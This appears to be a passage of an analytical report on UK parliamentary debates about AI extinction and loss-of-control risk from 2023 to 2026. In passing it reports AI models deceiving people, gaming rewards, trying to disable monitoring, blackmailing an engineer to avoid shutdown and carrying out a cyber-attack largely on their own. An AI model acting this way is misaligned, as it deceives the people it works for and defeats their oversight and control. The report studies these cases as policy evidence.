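Scully replied with a long account of what the government had spent and which international bodies it had joined. He mentioned £900 million for computing and £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team working on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. He said AI could make the economy 10.3% bigger by 2030. He told Jones that he was "absolutely right to look at the risks and talk about the dangers", and that he should be careful about concluding that the government saw no need for legislation. Scully named no danger himself and did not respond to the idea of shared testing facilities. Neither man brought up the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

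### After Downing Street's statement

Sunak had promised "guardrails" for AI on 18 May. LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentions threats to jobs and from disinformation alongside his promise. Six days later, the Downing Street statement added existential threats.

At Prime Minister's Questions on the day of that statement, the Conservative MP Matt Warman asked about AI for the second time in two weeks. BT had just announced tens of thousands of job losses, and Warman wanted a map of the jobs and regions that AI would affect most. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Sunak replied that AI had to be introduced "safely and securely", then talked about skills. He did not mention existential risk to the Commons that day, though his office used the phrase in its account of his meeting with the AI executives.

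The new emphasis spread unevenly, as descriptions of the Taskforce show. On 24 May Scully told an MP in a written answer that it was responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in new types of AI. The UK government's statement that day gave the same aim but added that the Taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety, which would inform other countries' work. By July Sunak was describing its early phase as funded specifically for safety research.

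Ministers became more willing to talk about serious risks in June, usually in connection with the summit. On 13 June, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that the summit would help countries evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI", according to Parallel Parliament, but she did not say which risks these were. Backbenchers had asked her about AI and diplomacy, and Paul Holmes, a Conservative, followed up with a question about working with the Americans.

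The technology department answered questions the next day, in exchanges recorded by Parallel Parliament. Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party said Snapchat's chatbot had encouraged a journalist posing as a 13-year-old girl to meet a 35-year-old man. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative former culture secretary, urged Smith to regulate quickly instead of waiting for the technology to develop. She replied that regulation was different from legislation and that existing regulators could do the job. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones called the White Paper "already out of date", but asked about training workers.

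Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow technology secretary, then asked whether Smith agreed with the Prime Minister that the White Paper was "now defunct". Smith didn't answer directly and called the government's approach "pro-innovation". Powell had noticed a real mismatch between the policy of relying on existing regulators and the Prime Minister's decision to host a summit on AI safety. She used it to accuse the government of disorganisation, but did not ask whether ministers thought AI could kill everyone.

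### The Lords question of 26 June

Peers came closer to asking. Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a crossbencher and former Bishop of Oxford, had tabled an oral question on what the government was doing to reach a global agreement on regulating advanced AI. Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces the exchange. Camrose's prepared answer was much like his written answer in May. He again referred to the White Paper, the G7 and "trustworthy AI", and the main addition was the summit.

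Harries called advanced AI "epoch-making for the future of humanity". He asked whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives, and whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might be a model for monitoring AI. Camrose said he did not envisage excluding China from discussions of "frontier risks", because it ranked second in the world in AI, but that involving it carried its own risks. He did not say whether the agency might be a model.

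Lord Clement-Jones asked how Camrose could reconcile the White Paper's "tentative and voluntary" approach with a Prime Minister who said that unregulated AI posed "an existential threat to humanity", and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming. His description of Sunak's view went further than Downing Street had on 24 May, when it reported only that Sunak and the executives had discussed existential threats. Camrose objected to the word "tentative" and defended the White Paper as agile, but did not dispute the description of Sunak's view.

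The Conservative Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate was the only peer to warn against overregulation. He worried that it would prevent Britain from using AI to the full, and that there might be "nothing to fear but fear itself". He never named the existential threat, but he was probably discounting it too, since he spoke straight after Clement-Jones. Camrose agreed about the benefits, added "but so too are the risks", and said that the Taskforce would look out for both.

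Lord Reid of Cardowan, a Labour former home secretary, disagreed with Kirkhope. He said that AI would be more intelligent than people "within a very short period" but would have no empathy. He argued that anything without empathy was by definition psychopathic and would achieve its ends by any means. He wanted an ethical framework before the technology got so far ahead that it became "impossible to control". His remarks count as asserting the risk because he himself warned of a permanent loss of control.

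Reid's reasoning was weaker than Cohen's. A lack of empathy does not by itself make something dangerous, since a pocket calculator has none either. A psychopath is dangerous because his goals conflict with other people's, and Reid did not explain why an AI's would. Cohen had at least tried to explain this, by describing a system trained on rewards that it could one day seize.

Camrose nonetheless accepted most of it. He said that opinions varied on whether and when AI would become more intelligent than humans, "but the risk is there". He added that unless countries took due account of the risks, "the scenario that the noble Lord paints will become reality". The first remark is ambiguous, because "the risk" could mean only that machines will overtake people in intelligence. The second is less ambiguous. Taken literally, it is a prediction that AI will escape control if governments fail to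 act, and he did not say that the probability was low. He may not have meant to go so far in an unscripted reply.

The remaining questions were on other subjects. The Archbishop of York said that what is best in people is beyond rationality, and quoted the Gospel on laying down one's life for one's friends. He asked whether the summit would include civil society as well as business leaders, and Camrose promised "a broad church". Lord Patel, a crossbencher, was concerned about the threat to industries. Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, doubted that the Online Safety Bill covered new threats from AI, and asked what ministers would do if, after it passed, they found they needed more rules. Camrose said the government had tried to make the bill future-proof and that discussions continued.

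### Why Camrose's answers differed

Some of the difference between the May and June answers comes from the form of the question. Officials had days to draft the written reply to Birt, while Camrose had to answer Reid on the spot. Camrose's prepared opening on 26 June was nearly as bland as the written reply, and he said something new about the risk only when peers pressed him, in his answer to Reid.

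But Downing Street's change better explains why Camrose was willing to say them. The answers to Birt's questions in April and May had gone no further than the White Paper. By late June, Downing Street had listed existential threats among the risks, Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety, and Clement-Jones had just reminded the House of what he understood to be the Prime Minister's position. If Camrose, a junior minister, had dismissed Reid's question, he would have seemed to contradict the Prime Minister. The comparison with Birt is imperfect, because Birt never asked about loss of control, and Camrose might have given Reid a similar answer in May.

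Outside pressure probably influenced Parliament and the government more than they influenced each other. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that recent claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Scientists and company executives made those claims most prominently that spring.

Routine answers changed less. Scully opened a written answer of 31 May with two sentences on responsible research and the White Paper's principles, then mentioned £2 million for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. On 26 June he warned another MP that AI "could also pose significant national security and safety risks", but on 30 June he opened his answer to a question about regulating AI the same way as in May. By then the department had adopted the new tone in some of its standard paragraphs,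 but not all.

### Sunak before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the select committees, questioned Sunak on 4 July. Clark asked five of the 114 numbered questions. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023) shows that Clark asked first about the biggest benefit of AI and then about the biggest danger.

Sunak divided the risks into four groups: upheaval in the economy and society, misuse such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks, models that can act in the real world by using tools, and "capability overhangs", which are abilities that a model already has but nobody has yet discovered. He said this last group "kind of trends into the area of more existential risk", because people did not yet understand what the models might be able to do. He treated national security as a separate subject that he could say little about.

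The Prime Minister had now told MPs in person that existential risk was among his concerns, three and a half months before his October speech. His statement was very guarded, and he did not say what might happen to people or how likely it was. Not knowing what a model can do is a reason to test it, but it doesn't explain how the model could cause extinction. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported him as saying that the risk must be taken seriously, which is firmer than anything in the transcript.

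Clark did not ask Sunak to explain. The New Statesman (2023) complained that no questioner had time to develop a proper line of questioning, and the chair soon told members to be quicker. Clark used his three remaining questions to ask about the summit and legislation. When asked whether he would invite all countries to the summit, Sunak talked of "like-minded countries", although Camrose had told peers eight days earlier that he did not envisage leaving China out. Sunak said an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was "long into the distance".

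Sunak thought the government could do a lot without new legislation. He listed possible safeguards, including watermarks on AI output and the reporting and licensing of large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. When Clark pointed out that the companies themselves were calling for legislation, Sunak said that they wanted guardrails, and that the first stages might need only access to the models and safety tests. On 12 July a member asked the department what it was doing to implement the reporting and licensing Sunak had mentioned. Scully's reply of 20 July began with the need for guardrails, then returned to the existing framework of principles, standards and assurance tools.

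## The first general Commons debate on AI, 29 June 2023

Three days after Camrose told peers that "the risk is there", the Commons debated AI. Matt Warman, who had twice asked Sunak about AI that spring, had applied to the Backbench Business Committee for the debate. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023) records his surprise that MPs had never held a general debate on "the issue of our age". He had been partly responsible for AI as a minister, and thought the subject had moved on a lot even since the White Paper. He wanted MPs to give their views and the government to use AI to improve public services.

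The debate lasted a little over two hours, on a neutral motion that the House "has considered artificial intelligence". Nine members made speeches, and a tenth, the Conservative David Davis, intervened once to say that international rules would be futile without China.

None of the nine speakers argued as their own view that AI might end humanity, and none mentioned the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which Hinton and hundreds of others had signed a month earlier. Three Conservatives gave reasons to worry less about disaster.

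### Warman's drone

Warman told the House a senior American colonel's story about a drone experiment, then said the experiment had never taken place. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying targets. When its human controller told it not to attack, it killed the controller. When it was no longer allowed to do that, it attacked the control tower that relayed the controller's orders. Warman then told MPs that the colonel had misspoken, and that some of them might have believed the story seconds earlier.

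He used the story to argue that AI was already damaging public trust in technology and in democracy. It is an odd example, because a colonel spread the false story and AI had no part in it. The story better illustrates what Cohen had told Clark's committee in January, since the drone is rewarded for doing something and removes a person who stands in the way. Nobody ran the experiment, so the story isn't evidence for or against Cohen's claim.

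Warman said the most hyperbolic AI headlines were mostly about old crimes that AI let people commit more effectively. His main argument was that the "real risk" was failing to seize every opportunity, because using AI was also the way to fend off its worst effects. For example, he said, more students would hand in fake essays if they knew their teachers didn't use AI.

That argument works for essays but is less convincing for bioweapons, which Warman had mentioned in passing, because a school or hospital that uses more AI does not stop somebody making a pathogen. He also compared the risk of missing out only with the risk from people who misuse AI, and left out the risk of losing control of it, though he had just told a story about that. A minute later he made the narrower claim that the greatest risk "to progress in our public services" came from not using AI. This is easier to defend, and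 someone who expected AI to cause human extinction could agree with it.

### Clark and the talk of recent weeks

Greg Clark said that much of the talk about AI's catastrophic potential was speculative, "the work of fiction", and ahead of any known pathway. He said that warnings "in recent weeks" of AI killing many humans in the next couple of years needed "cool, analytical heads" and concrete proposals.

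Clark named nobody, but he was probably thinking of Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Foundation Model Taskforce. Clifford had given an interview to TalkTV on 5 June. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he said that the models expected within two years could produce threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans", referring to biological weapons and cyber-attacks. When the presenter asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, as a percentage, he said only that the chance was "not zero". He discussed that possibility separately, as a question of what happens once people create an intelligence greater than their own, and called a two-year timescale for this the "bullish end of the spectrum".

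The headlines were blunter, and The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) is typical. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reports that Clifford later said such headlines did not reflect his views.

Clark's criticism fits the headlines better than the interview. Clifford had described how somebody could use AI to find a recipe for a weapon. This isn't fiction in the way the drone was, although one could doubt that the models of 2025 would be good enough. It is also a catastrophic risk rather than an extinction risk, so Clark was discounting the less extreme of Clifford's two warnings.

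Clark's better argument for keeping calm was that rules written in haste might prove unworkable, and other countries would then ignore them. This holds however likely disaster is. He was not against acting, since he said there was time to regulate "but not much time".

He said he would draw on the evidence his committee had heard, and discussed bias, the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do, access to data and computing power, competition, copyright, liability and jobs. On privacy, he asked whether a bank should be able to downgrade a customer's credit rating after seeing a payment to divorce solicitors. He didn't mention Cohen or Osborne, although his committee included existential risk in its list of challenges two months later.

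### Millar's engineering case

Robin Millar, the Conservative MP for Aberconwy, was the only speaker to give technical reasons for not fearing an AI takeover. He said he had no expertise, but he had been interested in AI since he first used ELIZA, an early program that imitated a counsellor.

Millar began by contrasting AI's ability to find patterns with general intelligence. He said a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours and knows without being told that a falling tree is dangerous, while an AI needs billions of images and has to learn about falling trees separately. From this he concluded that AI has no mind of its own, could have no motivation "of its own origin" and could not operate beyond the limits of its programming and hardware.

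He then said that AI calculates quickly by running many calculations at once across central processing units. Attempts to get more out of each processor had brought rapidly diminishing returns since the mid to late 2010s, he said, so a tenfold increase in speed would take about ten times the hardware or enormous expense. He therefore thought a sudden take-off of general AI was very unlikely, and that people could not be "suddenly blindsided" by a "malevolent global intelligence" of the kind seen in films.

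The claim about motives is true in a sense, but it doesn't answer Cohen, whose argument never required an AI to invent a goal. People supply the goal when they choose what to reward, and the danger comes from how the system pursues it. Millar took Warman's drone story to show that AI can work only with the data and rules it has been given. But in that story the controller dies because the drone follows its rules perfectly. Later, criticising the European Union's AI Act, Millar said that AI was "exceptionally good at finding loopholes in rules-based systems". His two positions conflict, because rules are not much of a safeguard if AI is that good at finding loopholes in them.

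An exchange with Dawn Butler exposed the same problem. Millar had suggested that an AI system isn't biased unless somebody intentionally programs it to be. Butler replied that a system trained on biased data will be biased, and he told her she was "absolutely correct", apparently without noticing that she had contradicted him. A system that can learn a prejudice nobody intended might learn other unwanted tendencies too.

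Some examples of this, unlike the drone, are real. In 2016 OpenAI reported that it had trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points, and had expected it to try to win the race. Instead, the AI scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the course. The AI had no motive of its own, so this example doesn't contradict Millar's claim about motives, but it still didn't do what its makers wanted.

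His point about processors was already weak in June 2023. Developers trained large models mostly on graphics processors, which suit parallel work much better than the central processing units he described. More importantly, ChatGPT came out after the slowdown he dated to the 2010s. Companies had bought far more hardware, though he seemed to think the expense would hold them back.

Progress also depends on how well researchers use the hardware they have, and AI has begun to help with this. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. The gain was small but needed no new chips, so the rate of progress can change even when the supply of processors is fixed.

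It is harder to judge whether general AI could arrive suddenly. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since told BBC Newsnight that AI is nearing the point where it could develop without human input. He wanted the industry to have a way of slowing down. If AI begins to improve itself, progress could speed up a great deal even without many more processors. But Clark's is one executive's forecast, and Millar may still be right that there will be no overnight leap.

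Even if he is, he hasn't shown that people are safe. A dangerous system could arrive gradually, with everyone watching, and companies could still keep building it because each step was profitable. Cohen expected an AI to behave well while it was weak, so a slow approach might give people more time to study the problem without giving them a clear warning.

### Jobs, faces and ABBA

Most of the debate was about subjects other than catastrophic or extinction risk. Butler, a former computer programmer, compared people's attitudes to AI with three friends at a party: one gets very drunk, one sits in the corner, and one, Butler herself, is the driver who stays sober and makes sure everyone gets home. By staying sober she meant paying attention to discrimination. She described passport software that kept telling a disabled applicant that their eyes were closed, and warned that medical AI would inherit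 the flaws of body mass index, a measure devised by a nineteenth-century astronomer to describe the average man.

Butler and Clark disagreed about facial recognition. Clark cited a study for the Metropolitan Police that had found no evidence of racial bias. Butler said the force's own report did show bias, particularly in identifying black and Asian women. She wanted a digital Bill of Rights and new, legally binding rules, and accused ministers of letting the technology "off the leash". Facial recognition may have taken up more time than extinction partly because Parliament could check straight away whether the software misidentifies black women, and act on it.

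Darren Jones talked about work and inequality. He asked who would pay for public services if AI left fewer people in work, and doubted that American technology companies would. He said universal credit, the main welfare payment, would not cover the mortgages of workers on middle incomes. He wanted free training, and for workers to share the gains through better pay or a shorter week.

In his May debate Jones had asked for international testing of the most advanced systems. In June he said that the government's role was "not about legislation and regulation" but about services, welfare and the social contract. When someone had recently asked him whether he worried that AI would create a world of despair for his children, he had answered that he was more worried about climate change. His reason was that governments had ignored climate change since the 1970s but still had time to shape AI.

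John Nicolson, the Scottish National Party's culture spokesperson, feared that young musicians would sign away the rights to their voices and faces in their first contracts. He also objected that the White Paper would let companies and public bodies test experimental AI on the public and fix the flaws afterwards.

Jo Gideon, a Conservative, came closest to describing a permanent loss of control when she said, "Once AI is beyond our control, implementing safeguards becomes implausible." Out of context, this sounds like Lord Reid's warning three days earlier, but it is too ambiguous to count as asserting the risk. She had just been talking about a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, which had wrongly accused families and led to children being taken into care, and she went on to lending decisions. She probably meant that officials could lose control of how organisations use AI, and that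 it would then be too late to write rules.

Alex Davies-Jones, closing for Labour, was the only speaker to use the word "existential". She said that her party recognised concerns about risks "from the immediate to the existential", which needed to be "handled with care". This is just enough to suggest that she took the risk seriously, but she said nothing more about it. She asked what the minister thought of regulating foundation models and finished by discussing slow broadband.

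Labour had a stronger proposal it could have raised. According to The Irish Times, Lucy Powell had told the Guardian in early June that developers should need a licence to build advanced models, as companies do for medicines and nuclear power. Davies-Jones didn't repeat the proposal, so Scully didn't have to respond to it.

### A weaker line than Sunak's

Scully replied for ten minutes. He acknowledged "unique risks" and said the autumn summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", but did not say what those risks were. He did not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". He said Clark's call for cool heads went to the heart of the matter, and dismissed Davies-Jones's speech as "word soup".

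This was clearly weaker than the language used by the Prime Minister and by Camrose, a minister in Scully's own department. Downing Street had listed existential threats on 24 May, and Sunak mentioned existential risk to Clark and the other committee chairs five days after the debate. Camrose had given the Lords a stronger statement on the Monday, but Reid had pressed him for it, and no MP pressed Scully. Warman, Clark and Millar had all argued for less alarm, so Scully would have had to go further than his own backbenchers without being asked.

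Unlike the January hearing, the debate did not produce headlines about the end of the world. The Press Association's report, which LBC published as *Dawn Butler* (2023), was about discrimination, facial recognition and data rights.

### The same subject in December 2025

MPs returned to the risks of AI on 10 December 2025, in a 90-minute debate that was one of five in Westminster Hall that day (Hansard, 2025). This time the motion was about "AI safety", which gave members more reason to talk about danger, so the comparison with June 2023 is not quite fair.

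Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a later debate by saying that the risk from advanced AI "may be existential and cause the end of our species" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which nobody had mentioned in the June 2023 debate, a month after it was published. He also thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, for helping him prepare. Campaigners from another group, ControlAI, were in the public gallery.

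Mohamed supported his case with examples of AI deceiving people. One model had pretended to be a person with a visual impairment to get a human's help, and Meta's CICERO had misled other players in the board game Diplomacy. These examples support one step in the argument, that AI can deceive, but they don't show that it could defeat humanity. Members could have used both in Warman's debate, because Meta had published its work on CICERO in November 2022 and OpenAI had reported the lie about the impairment in March 2023. Mohamed also had later evidence, including tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 concealed its intentions.

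Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had found an OpenAI model trying to disable the mechanisms that monitored it. He called for a global ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Nobody had proposed anything similar in June 2023. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, said people did not have to be catastrophists to worry about putting poorly understood systems into military hardware. She then spent most of her three minutes on bias against women.

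As in 2023, most of the 16 speakers concentrated on more immediate problems, including chatbots that discuss suicide with teenagers, faked sexual images, fraud and novelists' copyright. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, argued much as Warman had that AI mostly made existing harms quicker and easier. Butler chaired the debate, so she could not make a speech.

Conservative MP Ben Spencer acknowledged that members had raised existential risk, but objected that it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. He wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly. His objection is a serious difficulty for Lake's prohibition, but it does not address whether superintelligence would be safe. If superintelligence would kill its makers too, a hostile state has its own reason not to build it. Spencer would have needed to argue that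 such states would not believe this, or would take the chance anyway.

Kanishka Narayan, the Labour technology minister who replied, was no more forthcoming than Scully had been. He said the government's AI Security Institute had tested over 30 advanced models and had helped companies strengthen safeguards against biological weapons. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and he answered Lake's call for a prohibition by saying Britain was working closely with its allies.

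## The Lords debate on advanced AI, 24 July 2023

Peers debated advanced AI 25 days after Warman's debate in the Commons, and their motion was equally neutral. Hansard (2023) records the debate in Lords volume 832, and Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces the speeches. Twenty-eight members spoke in just under three hours. No MP had argued in June that AI might end humanity, but one peer gave almost his whole speech to that possibility, and others said whether they believed it.

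### Why crossbenchers chose the subject

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer at the design firm Atkins, opened the debate and said that several other crossbenchers had also proposed the topic, including Baroness Kidron, Lord Patel and Lord Harries. Harries had asked ministers about a global agreement a month earlier. Kidron and Patel did not speak in the debate.

Ravensdale gave two reasons for wanting the debate. Large language models had improved so quickly that people were asking about existential risk again, and he thought Parliament should be discussing AI far more than it was. He also believed that events had made parts of the White Paper outdated and that ministers were rethinking their strategy, so peers had a chance to influence it.

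Lord Bassam, for Labour, later praised the crossbenchers' independence and expertise, and said they far outnumbered the speakers from political parties. Fifteen crossbenchers spoke, compared with 12 party members and a bishop, so the margin was smaller than he suggested.

### How the speeches divide

Nobody published a tally of peers' opinions, so the one below comes from reading each speech against the five kinds of response defined earlier.

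| Response to extinction or permanent loss of control | Number | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted the risk | 2 | Fairfax, Watson |
| Took it seriously | 8 | Ravensdale, Browne, Bishop of Oxford, Bilimoria, Skidelsky, Chandos, Bassam, Camrose |
| Discounted it | 6 | Stowell, Giddens, Rees, Holmes, St John, Devon |
| Dismissed or mocked it | 0 | |
| Gave no view of it | 12 | Kakkar, Houghton, Anderson, Primarolo, Chartres, Colville, Harries, Freyberg, Udny-Lister, Londesborough, Waverley, Clement-Jones |

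Seven of these placings are doubtful. Lord Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, said technological advance would inevitably become uncontrollable and irreversible, which puts him with Lord Fairfax. But when he said AI "could destroy us", he was thinking of autocrats and nihilists using it, and "us" may not have meant everyone. Lord Browne, a Labour former defence secretary, called AI "a potentially existential risk" like climate change. Few scientists expect climate change to kill everybody, so he may have meant only that the risk was very large.

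The Bishop of Oxford paraphrased what Pope John Paul II wrote in 1979 about technology in general, saying humanity was "rightly afraid" that it could become an instrument of self-destruction. Lord Bassam reported warnings that the downsides of AI "may become unmanageable" but did not mention extinction. Lord Skidelsky wanted to act on the warnings even though he distrusted the people giving them.

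Lord Holmes, a Conservative, and the Earl of Devon, a crossbencher, both complained about exaggerated fears without saying which fears they meant. Holmes spoke straight after a peer who had mentioned human extinction, so he probably had extinction in mind. He also called AI "such an existential issue" when he asked for more public debate, apparently meaning very important. Devon cited Ravensdale's remark about hyperbole but left out the rest of it, which was that peers should take the risks seriously anyway.

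Excluding these seven, five peers accepted the possibility and four discounted it. One of the five was Lord Bilimoria, a crossbencher and former president of the CBI, the business lobby, who addressed it in a single sentence. He read out fourteen risks, matching the list in the House of Lords Library (2023) briefing, and called the fifteenth, existential risk, "frightening, to say the least".

Most of the twelve who gave no view talked about something else, such as hospitals, journalism, productivity or surveillance at work. Lord Anderson, a barrister who had just reviewed Britain's surveillance laws, described a danger that might be catastrophic. Researchers looking for new drugs use AI to propose molecules and discard any it predicts will be toxic. Someone who told the AI to look for toxic molecules instead, he said, could find previously unknown chemical weapons with little more than a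 computer and an internet connection, though they would still have to make the substance.

### Weitzman, Cortés and the aeroplane

Ravensdale took his main argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that the case for spending heavily on climate change rests on the small chance of a terrible outcome. Ravensdale applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths, so a government can't ignore the risk merely because it is small.

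But the result depends on the probability assumed at the start. Weitzman could use measurements of how temperature responds to carbon dioxide, but nobody has data on how likely a superintelligence is to turn against its makers. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets an average of eight deaths and has little reason to worry. The argument works better as a case for research that might narrow the range of guesses, and Ravensdale mainly wanted research.

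He thought the government could not regulate something it did not understand, so he proposed a new public body modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. He warned that the supercomputing ministers planned for 2026 would let the British state train a single model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had. He also suggested giving the White Paper's principles the force of law.

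Ravensdale drew a comparison with the Aztecs, who saw Hernán Cortés's sails on the horizon in 1519 and soon lost their empire to a few hundred men. He exaggerated how few men it took, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and was helped by smallpox. The story does show that a society can meet a stronger power with little warning, but it is less useful for explaining why AI would be hostile. Cortés arrived with his own aims, whereas developers build AI and can test it before release. Explaining why AI would be hostile requires something like the argument about rewards that Cohen had given MPs in January.

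Fairfax said that five minutes was not long to discuss "the possible extinction of humanity". He acknowledged help from a young researcher at Cambridge, and said that forty years earlier people would have called him a fruitcake for saying such things. He briefly mentioned job losses, surveillance and disinformation, then turned to what he saw as the main problem, that humans were creating something more intelligent than themselves.

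Fairfax reported that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years. Researchers had worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, and on keeping AI under control, but Fairfax said they had made no significant progress and did not even agree on which proposals were credible. He interpreted the extinction statement as its signatories shouting "Fire!"

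Lord St John, a crossbencher, told the House that half of leading AI researchers put the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more. His figure seems to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and only about 17% of the people it contacted replied. He then asked whether peers would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers estimate the chance of a crash from tests and accident records, while AI researchers are giving opinions about machines that don't exist yet, so nobody has an equally reliable figure for AI.

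The passenger in Fairfax's question can also refuse to board, but Britain could not escape the danger by refusing to build AI, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people in countries that hadn't built it. This makes the risk harder to avoid, and also harder to justify, since most people never agreed to take it. The passenger also gains nothing special from the flight, whereas Fairfax himself said that AI might bring enormous benefits. A dying patient might accept a 5% risk to reach a hospital. The question is still a good reason to demand evidence of safety before anyone builds such a system, even if the true figure is nearer 1%.

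His proposals in 2023 were milder than his argument. He wanted risk assessments, outside audits, incident reports and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These would suit an aeroplane that might need repairs, but one would expect stronger measures for an aeroplane that nobody should board.

### What happened to the forecast for 2025

Fairfax told the House that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, saw a 50:50 chance that by 2025 neural networks would understand that they were machines, understand how their actions affected the world, and design, code and distribute "all but the most complex apps" without help.

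Later evidence supported the first half. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith told the Lords about an experiment in which an Anthropic model learned that it was about to be shut down and tried to blackmail the engineer in charge. The model used information about its own situation to choose what to do, whether or not it understood that information.

The second half was nearly right. By the end of 2025, coding agents could build and publish a simple app from a written description, but larger programs usually still needed a developer. Agents could also do complicated work with little supervision. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told peers about a Chinese state-sponsored cyber-attack in which Anthropic's model had carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks autonomously.

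The 50:50 forecast was clearly not scaremongering, though one outcome can't prove that it was well judged. The outcome also doesn't show that the larger warning was right, because a system that can write apps may be far from able to defeat humanity. The period that Fairfax attributed to Hinton and Bengio runs from 2028 to 2043.

### Others who thought it possible

Watson argued that countries were stuck in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off co-operating. He also said that humanity's interests align when it faces uncontrolled AI, which was close to Cohen's point about the button on Mars. If this is right, governments that agree about the danger are in a better position than the dilemma implies. Watson wanted preparations on the scale of those for pandemics. The rest of his speech was about copyright and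 the Beatles.

Viscount Chandos, another Labour peer, said the existential risk was not "to be lightly dismissed as scaremongering". He quoted Hinton's remark that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, but concentrated on regulation and fake news. Browne used his comparison with climate change mainly to ask who in Whitehall was in charge, since both problems cut across departments.

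### Failing networks

Lord Rees, an astronomer who had co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre for studying existential risk, spoke immediately before Holmes. He said that the headlines about "human extinction" might be scaremongering and that a takeover by superintelligence was not his main concern, although he might have been expected to side with Fairfax.

He was more afraid that people would come to depend on interconnected networks, which would then fail. Losing the electricity grid, satellite navigation or the internet could start a societal breakdown that spread worldwide. He put the misuse or malfunction of AI "on the scale of a pandemic", which makes it a catastrophic risk.

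Rees therefore discounted extinction but still worried about AI. His scenario requires only bad software in too many important places, not superintelligence or a hostile goal, so it is easier to believe than Fairfax's. Their remedies overlap, since Rees wanted thorough testing before wide deployment and rules that companies could not escape by moving abroad. He said the jury was out on whether robots would be "idiot savants" or show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence.

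Lord Giddens, a sociologist and Labour peer, referred to Hinton's view that AI was an existential threat and said, "I do not wholly agree with this". He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. If he is right, AI may be unable to do without people, but it might still be able to harm them. Giddens expected humans and intelligent machines to merge gradually and saw little prospect of reversing this.

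### Scaremongers and repentant Frankensteins

Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, spoke second. She said peers should not let "scaremongering about the future" distract them from present opportunities and risks. Her committee had just launched an inquiry into large language models, and she hoped it would separate hype from reality. She didn't want to be blinded by technology firms' rosy predictions or by "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation".

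She also thought it was convenient for the "big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on. Half an hour later, Fairfax made nearly the opposite accusation, that people who saw nothing to worry about were talking up their own commercial interests. Both had a point, because a company can profit from public confusion and from public complacency, but neither accusation helps much in deciding whether AI is dangerous. Fairfax's charge also fits poorly with the extinction statement he had just quoted, which leaders of the biggest AI companies had signed. Stowell's suspicion doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who no longer worked for Google.

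St John said he did not believe there was an existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task. He said general AI was still a theoretical concept.

St John's argument holds only if developers focus on narrow AI, and in 2023 they were not doing so. ChatGPT could already write essays, translate and produce code, and OpenAI had been founded to develop AGI. St John himself had just pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He was right that nobody had built a system as capable as a person at everything, but Fairfax was asking peers to prepare for later. In February 2026, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, told the House that general-purpose AI was improving faster than experts had anticipated, citing the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that day (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

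Skidelsky, an economic historian and crossbencher, is the hardest to classify, because he doubted the people giving the warning much more than the warning itself. He went through the Future of Life Institute's proposals for controlling AI and called them "very sensible and very difficult". Then he said he did not "quite buy the story of all those repentant Frankensteins", apparently meaning technologists who build these systems and then express horror at them. But he thought only international co-operation could prevent uncontrollable consequences, and that a pause was impossible as long as states saw AI as a military race. "The race itself has to stop", he said.

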